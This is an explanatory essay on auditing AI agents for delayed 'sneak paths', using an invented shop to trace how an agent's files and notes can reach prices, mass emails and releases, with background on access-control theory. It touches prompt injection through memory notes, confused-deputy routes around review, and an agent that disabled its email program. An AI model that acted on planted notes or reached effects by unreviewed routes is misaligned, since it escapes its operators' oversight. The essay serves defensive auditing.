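Jamieson and colleagues (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, describe a more detailed search for computer-controlled equipment such as power grids and chemical plants. It isn't a form of sneak analysis, but it also traces paths from a source, in this case an attacker, to a harmful result. Analysts first identify hazardous control actions by asking four questions about each command:

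- Would it be dangerous not to give the command?
- Would it be dangerous to give it?
- Would it be dangerous to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- If the command is continuous, would it be dangerous for it to last too long or stop too soon?

These questions are close to ECSS's but come from system-theoretic process analysis, a different method that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson helped to develop. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and that some, including HAZOP, rely on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete. Sneak analysis is about as old, but part of this criticism doesn't apply to it because it has never relied on the assumption that accidents start with a broken part.

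Next, the analysts model the computers, programs, connections and defences, and mark the attack steps that could cause a hazardous control action. Software joins the steps into a graph and searches for the routes that a skilled attacker could complete fastest. It also identifies points that many routes pass through, where added protection could block all of those routes.

Jamieson and colleagues give the example of an electricity generator, which can be destroyed by connecting it to the grid when the two are out of step. In a 2007 test, engineers wrecked a 28-tonne generator this way in less than a minute. Normally a protection relay would detect the excess current and disconnect the generator in time, so an attacker would have to interfere with both the relay and the device that keeps the generator in step. Raising the relay's current limit does no damage by itself, so the changed setting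 could remain in place, like the old code on Knight's server, until something else went wrong.

The part of the process that searches for attack routes has some empirical support. Researchers used an earlier tool of the same family to predict the time needed to break into six systems in a cyber defence exercise. The predictions had a statistically significant correlation with participants' actual times. This is evidence that such models can capture how difficult an attack is, but it doesn't show that they include every route.

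The combined process has less support. Jamieson and colleagues tried the new step, which connects hazardous control actions to attack routes, on actions from a gas transmission network. They acknowledge that nobody has yet applied the whole process to a single system. Building a detailed model also takes considerable effort. In an earlier study, a model of a representative part of one generator's control system had 270 components and about 500 relationships.

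### Parts that analysts can't see inside

ECSS expects path analysis to find little of significance when a system is so complicated that the analysts have to simplify it. Its example is a system drawn as a couple of "black box" microprocessors, with inputs and outputs but no internal detail. Suppose such a box has ten inputs and ten outputs. If the analysts don't know which inputs affect which outputs, they have to allow for 100 possible connections, and most of the paths they trace may not exist. If they guess which connections are real, they may leave out the one that matters. The same difficulty would arise with a language model, because its developers can't reliably say which parts of its input will affect a given action.

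For these systems, ECSS recommends skipping path analysis and checking only the individual components against their clues. It also sees little use in path analysis for very simple systems, presumably because they have few places for a hidden path. ECSS considers the method best suited to electrical systems and to electronics with separate components and relatively few integrated circuits.

Gregory is more optimistic and argues that no other safety method can replace some features of sneak path analysis, such as the way it explicitly identifies design flaws. Gregory's revised procedure extends HAZOP, so companies that already carry out HAZOPs could add it to their existing studies. It might also help with black boxes, because a HAZOP team can ask what would happen if a computer sent a command at the wrong time, even if the team doesn't know what inside the computer would cause that.

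Gregory applied the procedure to practical examples and reports that it is repeatable, efficient and suitable for a range of technologies. Repeatability would be an improvement, since ECSS says that different groups reviewing the same design seldom reach the same results. But Gregory developed the procedure, so a trial in which separate teams used it on the same system would be more convincing.

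## How would a sneak-path audit of an agent be carried out?

An auditor could trace what an agent can write, what reads it and what happens next, much as Boeing's analysts traced current from power to ground. Nobody appears to have published a sneak analysis of a real AI agent, so the audit below, of an invented shop, is an illustration based on ECSS's procedure, not a validated method.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published attempt. It applies system-theoretic process analysis, the method Leveson helped develop, to a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. In its example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for, even though every tool works properly and nobody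 has attacked the agent.

Doshi and colleagues asked whom the agent affects, what those people value and how the agent could harm those things. They turned the answers into rules, for example that an email must not contain anything that should be kept from its recipient. They described the agent's tools in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic, and a program checked every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found private data reaching an outside email address. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

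This is encouraging, although the model was small and the results were preliminary. It also leaves out delayed pathways, because the calendar agent causes each effect through its own tool calls.

Two other works deal with parts of the problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of a company's different agents can combine, so that designers can decide where to require approval. Zealynx, a security firm that sells audits, advises auditors to list every place where an agent's state can persist, including task queues, failed jobs waiting to be retried and saved approvals, and to ask who can write to each. Its list is practical advice rather than a tested method.

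### Translating the terms

Most of the terms of sneak analysis have a fairly natural equivalent for agents:

| Term | In a circuit | In an audit of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A battery | Anything the agent can write, such as a file, setting or message |
| Target | A relay that stops an engine | An effect that needs protection, such as a payment |
| Path | Wires and components | A chain of edges, each meaning "is read by" or "causes" |
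| Operating mode | Normal or emergency power | Working hours, night, a release, a week when the reviewer is away |
| Facilitation condition | Two switches are both on | A setting lets urgent changes skip review |

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) draws a similar map, with an edge wherever one item has permission to access or influence another. For instance, an edge joins a user to her own calendar but not to a colleague's. A permission map is a good start because companies' access settings already contain much of the information. But a program with permission to read hundreds of files may read only one, so the auditor also needs the schedules and settings that determine what it reads.

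The treatment of time has to change more. Current flows only when a whole circuit is complete, so ECSS's analysts can choose one operating mode and trace the paths available in it. A stored change can wait between steps. Suppose a path has *k* edges, and *M*ᵢ is the set of times at which edge *i* can operate. In a circuit, all the edges must operate together:

*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ … ∩ *M*ₖ ≠ ∅

In an agent's environment, they only have to operate in the right order:

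*t*₁ ≤ *t*₂ ≤ … ≤ *t*ₖ, with each *t*ᵢ in *M*ᵢ

The change must also last until the next step without anyone correcting or overwriting it. Suppose an agent works only from nine to five and changes a file that a job reads at 2 a.m. The two steps happen in different modes, so an analyst who traced one mode at a time would miss the path. The audit has to trace paths across modes, then check whether those modes can occur in the necessary order.

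### The shop and its map

The shop sells through a phone app. An agent works around the clock to maintain the app and its prices. It can write four things:

- **W1:** the app's source code
- **W2:** the workflow file that tells the CI service how to build and release the app
- **W3:** a table of prices
- **W4:** notes for its own later sessions

The owners want to protect three effects:

- **T1:** a change to production prices, which are the prices customers pay
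- **T2:** an email to all customers
- **T3:** a release of the app

To choose such targets, an auditor can borrow Doshi and colleagues' questions about who could be harmed and how. The auditor then asks the shop's staff what reads each item and draws the following edges:

| From | Edge | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | is read by | Release job | A person has approved the code |
| W2 | is read by | Release job | Someone saves a new version of the file |
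| Release job | causes | T3 | The build succeeds |
| W3 | is read by | Nightly import | It is 2 a.m. |
| Nightly import | causes | T1 | A price in the table has changed |
| T1 | causes, through a webhook | Mailing program to run | A price has fallen by at least a fifth |
| Mailing program | causes | T2 | None |
| W4 | is read by | Later session | A new session starts |
| Later session | causes changes to | W1, W2 and W3 | The notes lead the agent to make them |

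The app shows prices but can't change them or send email, so a release affects neither T1 nor T2. The release job has a credential for publishing the app, and the agent doesn't have that credential.

Each arrangement made sense to the people who set it up. The marketing team wanted to announce sales automatically. The engineers required a review of the app's code but not of the workflow file, because only one engineer edited that file at the time.

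The edge from W4 is less certain than the others because a model may ignore its notes, but it still belongs on the map. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on designing systems around language models, warns that a malicious entry in an agent's long-term memory can influence all its later sessions.

### Searching for the paths

Four sources and three targets make 12 pairs to check. When checking by hand, it is often easiest to work backwards from each target, because a company's access settings usually show which accounts can change its production prices, while there may be no record of everything that reads a particular file.

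1. **Production prices (T1).** Only the nightly import can change them, and it reads W3. A later session can edit W3 after reading W4. The auditor records W3 and W4.
2. **Email to all customers (T2).** The mailing program sends it after a large enough price cut. Anything that can change prices can therefore cause an email, so the auditor records W3 and W4 again.
3. **A release (T3).** The release job reads W1 and W2, and a later session can edit both after reading W4. The auditor records W1, W2 and W4.

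This makes seven reachable pairs. The shop wants the agent to improve the app and update prices, so two of them are intended and five need examination:

| | T1: prices | T2: email to all | T3: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W1: source code** | No path | No path | Intended, after review |
| **W2: workflow file** | No path | No path | Examine: no review |
| **W3: price table** | Intended, through the import | Examine: a price cut starts the mailing program | No path |
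| **W4: notes** | Examine: a later session edits W3 | Examine: a later session edits W3 | Examine: a later session edits W1 or W2 |

The notes can reach a release through the source code, which needs a reviewer's approval, or through the workflow file, which doesn't. An auditor who stopped after finding the first route might conclude that a person would always check the release. The search therefore has to record all eight paths, as well as every pair.

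In pseudocode, the search is:

```
for each target T:
    unfinished = a list containing the path [T]
    while unfinished is not empty:
        remove one path from unfinished
        for each item X with an edge to the first item in that path:
            if X is already in the path:
                record a possible loop
            else:
                put X at the front of a copy of the path
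                if the edges in the copy can operate in order:
                    if the agent can write X, record the copy
                    add the copy to unfinished

for each recorded path:
    mark it as intended or unintended
    for each edge in it:
        ask the clues for that kind of edge
```

The hardest step is checking whether a path's edges can operate in order. If the auditor doesn't know, it is safer to keep the path and ask whoever runs the system.

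After searching for effects that happen when they shouldn't, the auditor should go through the 12 pairs again to look for wanted effects that the agent could block. For example, if the agent damages the workflow file, it could prevent the release of an urgent security fix. The renamed "Invoices" folder was a fault of this kind, because it stopped a backup.

### Repairing the paths

The shop can deal with most of the unwanted paths with two changes. First, it removes the agent's permission to edit the workflow file. This eliminates the path from W2 to a release and the route from the notes that avoids review. The shop has to change the account's permissions, because just telling the agent not to edit the file would leave both paths in place.

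Second, the shop requires a person to approve any email to all customers. A price cut can then trigger only a draft email, which removes the paths from W3 and W4 to T2.

Four reachable pairs remain, and all of them follow the intended routes. W1 can reach a release after review, and W3 can reach production prices through the import. W4 can reach the same two targets, but only by leading a later session to edit W1 or W3.

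This count treats the two human checks differently. It includes the path from source code to a release, even though that path needs a reviewer, because the shop wants approved code to be released. It excludes the email paths because the price table was never meant to trigger emails, and a person now has to decide to send one. An auditor who worried that people might approve emails carelessly could keep the two email pairs, for a total of six.

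Both changes have drawbacks. An engineer now has to repair the workflow file when a release fails. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on the security of coding agents, warns that tight permissions can stop agents from finishing tasks and that frequent approval requests tire people. Approving a few mass emails a month is probably manageable. Requiring approval for every price change would also protect T1, but if the agent changed dozens of prices a day, people might soon stop reading the requests.

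There is therefore still no human check between the notes and production prices, so a mistaken or planted note could change prices the same night. The shop could make the import reject any price that falls by more than half, which would catch the most expensive mistakes but not small ones.

ECSS's report form records each problem's type, causes, effects, severity and recommended repair. ECSS also requires evidence that someone has made the repair and checked it. To check the repair for the workflow file, the auditor could try to edit the file from the agent's account and confirm that the system blocks the edit.

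The counts also depend on how cautiously the auditor draws the map. The agent probably reads the source code, workflow file and price table while it works, and any of these could contain a prompt injection. If the auditor adds an edge from each of them to a later session, all 12 pairs are reachable before the repairs.

A map on which everything is connected is little help in deciding what to repair first, but it is useful for testing the repairs. With both repairs in place, the cautious map has six reachable pairs, because W1, W3 and W4 can each reach T1 and T3. No path leads to an email without approval, and every path to a release still goes through review. The repairs therefore work even if every file the agent reads can influence it.

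### Faults on routes that the shop wants

An intended path can still do harm. The shop wants prices to go from the table to production, but this route could have faulty timing, a misleading display or a mislabelled tool.

**Timing.** Suppose the shop sells batteries in packs of ten for $20 and decides to sell them singly for $2. The agent changes the price first and then the pack size. If the import runs between the two edits, customers can buy ten batteries for $2 until the next night's import. The price table is correct by morning, so checking it then won't reveal the error. Before the repairs, the 90% price cut would also have triggered an email to every customer.

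ECSS has clues for similar faults in spacecraft software. One is to check whether a program can read a partly updated value, and another concerns groups of values that must change together. The shop's agent could prepare a complete new table and replace the old one in a single step.

The fault is easy to miss in testing because it is rare on any particular day. If the agent spends ten minutes a day editing the table at a random time, the chance that the import falls within those ten minutes is 10/1,440, or about 0.7%. Over a year, the chance that it happens at least once is

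1 − (1 − 10/1,440)³⁶⁵ ≈ 92%

**Indication.** At 5 p.m., the agent edits the price table, and the new prices are set to take effect at 2 a.m. The manager checks a dashboard, which shows nothing pending, and goes home. The dashboard counts only app releases waiting for review, so it leaves out the price change.

Miller describes an indicator that monitors the command sent to a relay instead of the relay itself, so it can show that the relay has operated when it hasn't. An agent's report of its own work can mislead people in the same way. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent with no tool for deleting email disabled its whole email program to keep something confidential, but it didn't reliably check that the sensitive information was gone.

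**Label.** Suppose the agent edits prices with a tool called "save draft". The name suggests that somebody will review the draft before it takes effect, but a sync job copies every draft into the table that the import reads. The agent could accidentally publish trial prices when it only wanted a colleague's opinion on them.

Miller gives the example of an aircraft switch labelled "EMERGENCY DOOR", which leaves unclear whether the switch opens or closes the door. The recommended label is "EMERGENCY DOOR OPEN". The shop's tool could be called "publish prices tonight". Labels matter at least as much for agents as for people, because a model usually relies on a tool's name and written description to decide when to use it.

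### Clues for agents

ECSS's clue list doesn't cover agents, so an auditor needs a new one. Each clue below belongs to a kind of edge:

| | Kind of edge | Question | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A timed job reads an item | Can the job run when a change is half finished? | Ten batteries sell for the price of one |
| 2 | A timed job reads an item | What does the job do if the item is missing, empty or renamed? | A backup finishes without copying anything |
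| 3 | Several programs read an item | Can they act on different versions? | The app shows one price and the checkout charges another |
| 4 | A program reads an address | Can the agent edit the recipient, folder or server? | A report goes to the wrong customer |
| 5 | A program loads code | Can the code change without another review? | A build includes code that nobody has checked |
| 6 | A later session reads text | Could the model treat it as an instruction, and who else can write it? | A stranger's sentence changes a price |
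| 7 | A controller reads a configuration | Does it delete whatever the configuration no longer mentions? | Tidying a file removes a working server |
| 8 | An event causes a job to run | What else does the event start? | A price cut emails every customer |
| 9 | An event causes a job to run | Does the job still work if events arrive in another order? | A cancellation arrives before its order, and the order goes ahead |
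| 10 | An executor causes an effect | Does it have permissions that the writer lacks, and does it check who asked? | A release job publishes for an agent that can't |
| 11 | A review allows an effect | Can the item change between approval and use? | The reviewer approves one version and customers get another |
| 12 | A review allows an effect | What happens if no reviewer is available? | A request goes through after two days without an answer |
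| 13 | An effect causes a new session | Can this repeat, and what stops it? | Each price change starts another |
| 14 | A program reads something left over | What remains after the task ends or the agent loses access? | A scheduled job outlasts the agent that created it |
| 15 | Any edge with a display or label | Does it describe what will really happen, and when? | A "draft" goes live overnight |

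Several of these clues adapt ones from older fields. Clue 8 resembles Miller's warning about a safety circuit that cuts off a high-voltage supply if someone opens the equipment door or the temperature rises too far. High temperature should also turn on the sprinklers, but if the two signals are wired together, opening the door turns on the sprinklers too. Clue 14 resembles an ECSS clue about tanks that still hold fluid after the supply is shut off.

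Other clues come from research on agents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a script can request another package without specifying a version. Clue 5 is included because the next run may install a newer version than the one somebody reviewed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes the problem in clue 11 and warns that leftover files and processes can endanger later tasks.

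Clue 10 covers confused deputies. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) points out that an ordinary request between programs carries the caller's identity, but a sentence given to an agent doesn't. Unless the developers reattach that identity before a tool call, the agent acts on its own authority, regardless of who asked. The same can happen further along a path. The shop's release job detects that the workflow file has changed but may not check who changed it.

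For clue 13, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines feedback paths that can repeatedly trigger actions that are costly or change something, without an effective limit. The shop's map would contain a loop if later sessions could rewrite their own notes, as they usually can. The loop would add no new source-target pairs, but a mistake in the notes could pass between sessions indefinitely.

The auditor should apply the clues to intended paths too, because the battery fault occurs there. The shop's map has 11 edges, counting the last row of its table as three, so checking every clue against every edge would take 165 questions. Most clues apply to only a few edges, so the audit needs far fewer.

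Nobody has measured how many faults this list would find or how many false alarms it would raise. ECSS advises analysts to discard clues that don't fit the system and add their own. It also asks them to list any new clues in the final report, so a company could gradually improve its list with questions based on its own accidents.

### What the auditor has to know

The audit is only as good as its map. To draw one, the auditor needs:

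- everything that the agent's accounts can write, including through other agents
- the schedules, webhooks, CI settings and start-up files that determine what reads those items
- the permissions of each program that acts on them
- the review rules, including exceptions for emergencies and absences
- the names and descriptions of the agent's tools
- the effects that the owners want, since the auditor can't otherwise separate intended paths from unintended ones

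The auditor should base the first list on the agent's actual permissions rather than a description of its job, because agents often have more access than they need. A list of only the files the agent normally edits could leave out most of the sources.

Tool descriptions may lack information the auditor needs. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing and calling them. Doshi and colleagues note that it has only minimal, optional labels for what a tool does. They propose requiring every tool to declare its capabilities, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. For delayed pathways, a required label for what reads the tool's output and when would also help, though the tool's developer often wouldn't know this.

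Documents can be wrong or out of date. ECSS tells analysts to check that their documents are consistent with one another, and to include at least one specialist in the kind of system they are studying. Baybutt recommends including people who know how staff actually work, since this can differ from the written rules, and warns against analysing a facility that "exists only on paper". In the shop, the written policy might require two reviewers for each release, while one person approves everything on Friday afternoons.

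Baybutt also suggests including someone from outside the facility, and says that teams with fewer than three or more than eight people can have problems. A small company may not have three suitable people, but it could at least ask whoever set up the webhook, because the engineers who maintain the agent may not know it exists.

When nobody knows what reads an item, a test can help. ECSS allows analysts to use prototypes when they can't answer a question from drawings or by asking experts. The shop could put a recognisable but harmless price into a separate test copy of its systems and check where it has appeared after a few days. This can confirm that an edge exists but can't rule out others, since some jobs run only once a month.

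A larger company would have too many items to trace by hand. With 200 writable items and 30 targets, there are 6,000 pairs, before counting the different paths between them. Software can do some of the tracing. *Agent Audit* (2026), for example, describes a program that examines agents' code and configuration before release. The company can also start with its most serious targets. ECSS gives priority to items that could cause serious harm, connect to many others, have several operating modes or change often. It also considers whether different suppliers made the connected parts, because each supplier may know little about the others' designs.

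### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes the system on the day the auditor drew the map. Its owners need to revise it when any of these changes:

- what the agent can write
- what reads those items, and with whose permissions
- who must approve an action, or what happens when nobody answers
- which files the harness loads into a session

A new model adds no paths if its tools, permissions and harness stay the same, but it may be more likely to use some of the existing ones, so the owners should reconsider which paths they can tolerate. A harness update can add a path by itself, for instance by loading a kind of instruction file that earlier versions ignored.

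*Agenra* (2026), which introduces a language for controlling what agents may do, observes that developers routinely revise agents' permissions and argues that they should check each revision for forbidden effects. A full audit after every revision would be too much work, so ECSS recommends keeping the intermediate results, such as the map and the table of modes, to let analysts examine only what a change affects.

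A new edge from *u* to *v* can add at most *a* × *b* reachable source-target pairs, where *a* is the number of sources that can reach *u* and *b* is the number of targets that can be reached from *v*. The auditor gets both numbers from the existing map, counting *u* in *a* if it is a source and *v* in *b* if it is a target.

Suppose that after the repairs, the marketing team connects a second mailing service, which skips the approval step and emails all customers whenever the shop releases a new version of the app. This adds an edge from T3 to T2. Two sources, W1 and W4, can reach T3, and T2 is the only target the new edge leads to, so there are two new pairs and the total rises from four to six. The agent can once again cause an email to every customer without approval.

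A check of the agent's permissions would find no change. The marketing team would have no reason to tell the auditor about the new service, since they see it as unrelated to the agent. The shop could have a program compare the current schedules, webhooks and access settings with the saved map every week and send the auditor any differences. This would be safer than requiring staff to report new jobs and webhooks, because people forget.

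## Can an audit be sure of finding every pathway?

The search in the shop audit always finishes, because its map has a fixed number of items and edges. But many real systems change their own maps as they run. Programs create files, owners share them, and one job may pass its permissions to another. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied whether anyone can predict the results of such changes.

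### A question with no general answer

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a subject can ever obtain a given right over a given object. A subject is something that acts, such as a running program, and an object is something it acts on, such as a file. Their model keeps the current rights in a table called an access matrix. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files and gives Joe limited access to them:

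| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | own | own |
| **Joe** | execute | read |

Subjects have columns as well as rows, because one subject can hold rights over another. Commands change the table. Each checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, the command for sharing a file checks that the giver owns the file, then adds a right to the receiver's row.

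A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Sam can always cause a leak by sharing his own files, so an analyst who wants a useful answer first removes the subjects she trusts and asks what the others could do without them.

The model can also represent a confused deputy. One example includes an "indirect" right, which lets a subject read a file through another subject that has permission to read it. An agent that can't release software itself, but can cause a release job to do so, has a similar indirect right.

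Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A rule based on that symbol and the machine's current state determines what the head writes, which state the machine enters next and whether the head moves left or right. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will eventually reach its final state.

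The proof turns a Turing machine into a set of permissions:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's right over itself records the symbol in its cell. The subject under the head has a second right over itself, named after the machine's current state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, deletes both, adds the new symbol and gives the new state to the neighbouring subject.
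4. If the head moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates another subject.

Only one command can apply at a time, so the changes in permissions match the machine's steps exactly. The right named after the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

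Few companies would build such a permission system on purpose, and the proof doesn't prevent an auditor from showing that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but people have proved that many useful grammars are unambiguous.

They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. That limit is too restrictive for most purposes, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. If commands can make several changes but can't create anything, an algorithm can still answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The known methods take exponentially long in the worst case.

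A similar difficulty arises if an agent leaves behind a program for something else to run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that looks for an even number greater than two that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproven when he wrote, is true. Running it could reveal a violation but could never prove that it is safe.

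Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody designs them. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about programs that arise by accident, but much less so if an agent or attacker is trying to get past the auditor.

### Restricted rules with a fast answer

The take-grant model avoids the difficulty by allowing only four kinds of change. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* that its safety question can be answered quickly. Snyder (1980) explains in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the model was a response to the negative result of Harrison and colleagues.

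The model is a graph in which an arrow from *x* to *y* shows *x*'s rights over *y*. Two of these rights, "take" and "grant", allow other rights to move:

- **Take:** if *x* can take from *y*, it can copy any right that *y* has.
- **Grant:** if *x* can grant to *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* has.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new item and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can delete its own rights over *y*.

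Rights can move in surprising directions. In Snyder's example, *a* can grant rights to *c* but has no permission to take any from *c*, yet it can still obtain a right that *c* holds over *b* if *c* cooperates. First *a* creates a new object, *d*, and gives *c* permission to grant rights to *d*. Then *c* grants *d* its right over *b*, and *a* takes that right from *d*. Here *d* works like a shared folder where one program leaves something for another to collect later.

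When every item is a subject, *p* can obtain a right over *q* if and only if somebody already holds that right and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects *p* to the holder. Passive objects such as files make the conditions on the chain more complicated, but an algorithm can still check them in time proportional to the number of items plus the number of arrows.

Subjects can create any number of new items without making the question harder. A new item can help two connected subjects exchange rights, but it can't join two unconnected parts of the graph.

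This analysis assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also studied theft, in which the original holders of a right never grant it. He notes that a holder "could be duped into participating" in a theft by granting some other right. He also worked out the minimum number of subjects that must act for a right to move. An auditor could use this number to decide which paths to examine first, since a path that needs one program to act is probably easier to trigger than one that needs five.

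But take-grant leaves out much of what matters in a delayed pathway. Its rules have no times or conditions, so it can't represent a job that runs at 2 a.m. or a price cut that triggers an email. It also tracks only rights. The agent that renamed the "Invoices" folder gained no right, and neither did the backup program, so a take-grant analysis would have found nothing wrong.

### Assuming that abilities are never lost

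Security analysts often use attack graphs to find out how an intruder could break into a network. *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* (Ammann, Pamula and colleagues) describes an attack path as a chain of exploits in which each one prepares the way for the next. Many attack-graph methods assume monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses an ability after gaining it.

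Suppose there are *n* possible abilities. If the attacker can gain and lose them, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. If the attacker only gains them, the analyst can keep one growing list. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applies this method to AI agents. It starts with the set *A* of abilities that an agent has and repeatedly adds whatever they make possible:

*C*₀ = *A*

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ together with the results of every rule whose conditions are all in *C*ᵢ

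The list can grow at most *n* times, and the order in which the analyst applies the rules doesn't matter. An efficient version takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *m* is the number of rules and *k* is the largest number of conditions in a rule. For 1,000 abilities and 5,000 rules with up to three conditions each, *n* + *mk* is 16,000. Without monotonicity, the same system could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

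Spera also shows why an auditor shouldn't check agents one at a time. If a forbidden action requires two abilities and two agents have one each, both pass when checked separately, but they can perform the action together. A map in which each arrow starts from a single ability can't represent this rule accurately. The auditor either draws an arrow from each ability, which causes false alarms, or draws no arrow and misses the path. Spera found rules with joint conditions in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks. His company has a commercial interest in the method, which is covered by a provisional patent, but the two-agent argument is simple enough for readers to check.

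The fast search needs a fixed list of possible abilities as well as monotonicity. Commands in a monotonic system can still create new subjects without limit, so the list might never stop growing. Purdue University's access control lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the general safety question is undecidable even in the monotonic case.

In practice, agents do lose abilities. *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses the same method, lists expired tokens, removed tools, revoked permissions and authentication timeouts. A search that ignores these losses finds too many paths. If an agent's publishing credential expires on Monday and the necessary approval arrives on Tuesday, the search will combine the two and report a release that can't happen. Such false reports waste the auditor's time, but ignoring losses doesn't make the search miss any real paths.

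*Safety as Computation* recommends repeating the calculation after an agent loses access to something, and the repeat takes no longer than the first calculation. But it can miss a pathway if it starts only from the agent's current permissions. Suppose an agent creates a scheduled job on Monday and loses access to the scheduler on Tuesday. The job can still run on Wednesday. To find this pathway, the auditor has to include what the agent has already left behind as well as what it can write now.

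A trigger that depends on something being absent is more dangerous to overlook. For example, a backup server might take over when the main server stops sending a regular signal, and some controllers remove a program when its line disappears from a configuration file. An agent can trigger either response by deleting something. A search that only adds abilities may miss both paths because it leaves out the effects of deletion.

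The auditor can fix this by treating "the file is absent" as another item that the agent can produce. Doing this for every file at most doubles the number of items, so the search stays fast. But the search may then report a path that requires the file to be both present and absent at once. The auditor therefore has to check whether the file in each reported path could be absent for one step and present for another.

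Specialists have also made mistakes with this assumption. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li showed that the 1976 paper's proof about systems whose commands make only one change wrongly assumed that such systems were monotonic. They published a corrected proof. The error didn't affect the 1976 paper's main undecidability proof.

*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that monotonic methods cannot represent real-world situations, but acknowledges that more exact methods scale poorly to large networks. For delayed pathways, a sensible compromise is to run the fast search first, with absences included, and then check the timing of the paths it finds.

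### Systems whose connections change

An auditor might instead watch a system and record which connections it uses. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) examines how much this method can miss when connections exist only some of the time. He divides a network into two halves and measures what it would take to keep them apart.

In his smallest example, one half of the network contains nodes 0 and 1 and the other contains nodes 2 and 3. At even-numbered steps, 0 connects to 1 and 2 connects to 3. At odd-numbered steps, 0 connects to 2 and 1 connects to 3. Someone who inspects the network at an even step sees no connection between the halves. But a message can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

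Suppose |*A*| connections between the halves are always present and another |*R*| appear together at one step in every *T*. Takashita derives four results:

- At most moments, an observer sees only |*A*| connections.
- A defender who wants to block them permanently has to block |*A*| + |*R*|.
- A defender who knows the timetable and blocks each connection only while it exists needs an average of |*A*| + |*R*|/*T* blocks.
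- A defender who watches for *w* consecutive steps and blocks whatever appears has a chance of min(1, *w*/*T*) of finding all the connections.

He tested these formulas on a simulated network of 16,384 nodes with a 14-step cycle. The two halves seemed unconnected 93% of the time, but permanently separating them required 8,192 blocks. With a few permanent connections added, an observer usually saw two crossings when there were really 8,194. A defender who knew the timetable needed only about 585 blocks on average, but the defence failed completely if the defender's clock was off by one step.

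The last formula gives a rough estimate of how likely observation is to catch a scheduled job. If a job runs on one day in every 30, someone who watches for a week has a 7/30 chance of seeing it, or about 23%. Reading the schedule would reveal the job immediately. The formula doesn't apply to a job triggered by an unpredictable event.

Takashita designed the simulated network to change rapidly, and ordinary networks may change much less. He applied the same measurements to records of connections between the large networks that make up the internet. Over two years, the number of different connections crossing a boundary was 1.8 to 2 times the number visible in a typical snapshot in 1997–2000, and 1.5 to 1.6 times in 2024–2026. These figures exclude connections that appeared because new networks joined. A snapshot of the internet is therefore fairly informative. A snapshot of an agent's environment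 is probably less informative, because many jobs and webhooks are active for only seconds at a time, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Takashita also tested the alternative, tracing what a program could do from its code. A stock-trading application had AI features that were not supposed to place orders. Its existing test searched one file for forbidden names, but one of those names appeared nowhere in the application, and the functions that placed orders were not on the list. Takashita mapped what each entry point was allowed to do and wrote a checker that followed calls through the code. When he planted eight faults, the checker found all eight and the old test found two. He built the checker and chose the faults himself, so the perfect score may not carry over to other programs.

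### One coding agent's tools

Takashita then asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools during one session and sort them into ten kinds of effect. He calls this inventory "a reading, not an audit". The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, and neither it nor Takashita tested what each tool did. The inventory also leaves out the harness's permission checks, which may block some calls.

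The agent listed 143 tools. It could see 43 at the start of the session and had to use a search tool to load the other 100. Takashita expected the hidden tools to add new kinds of effect, but the first 43 already covered all ten. One of them was a shell, which could produce five kinds of effect by itself:

| Effect | Still possible after removing every other tool for it? |
|---|---|
| Write a file | Yes, through the shell |
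| Start a program | Yes, through the shell |
| Use the network | Yes, through the shell |
| Change the code repository | Yes, through the shell |
| Read secrets stored in the environment | Yes, through the shell |
| Change an outside service | No |
| Publish something | No |
| Contact a person | No |
| Start another agent | No |
| Act at a future time | No |

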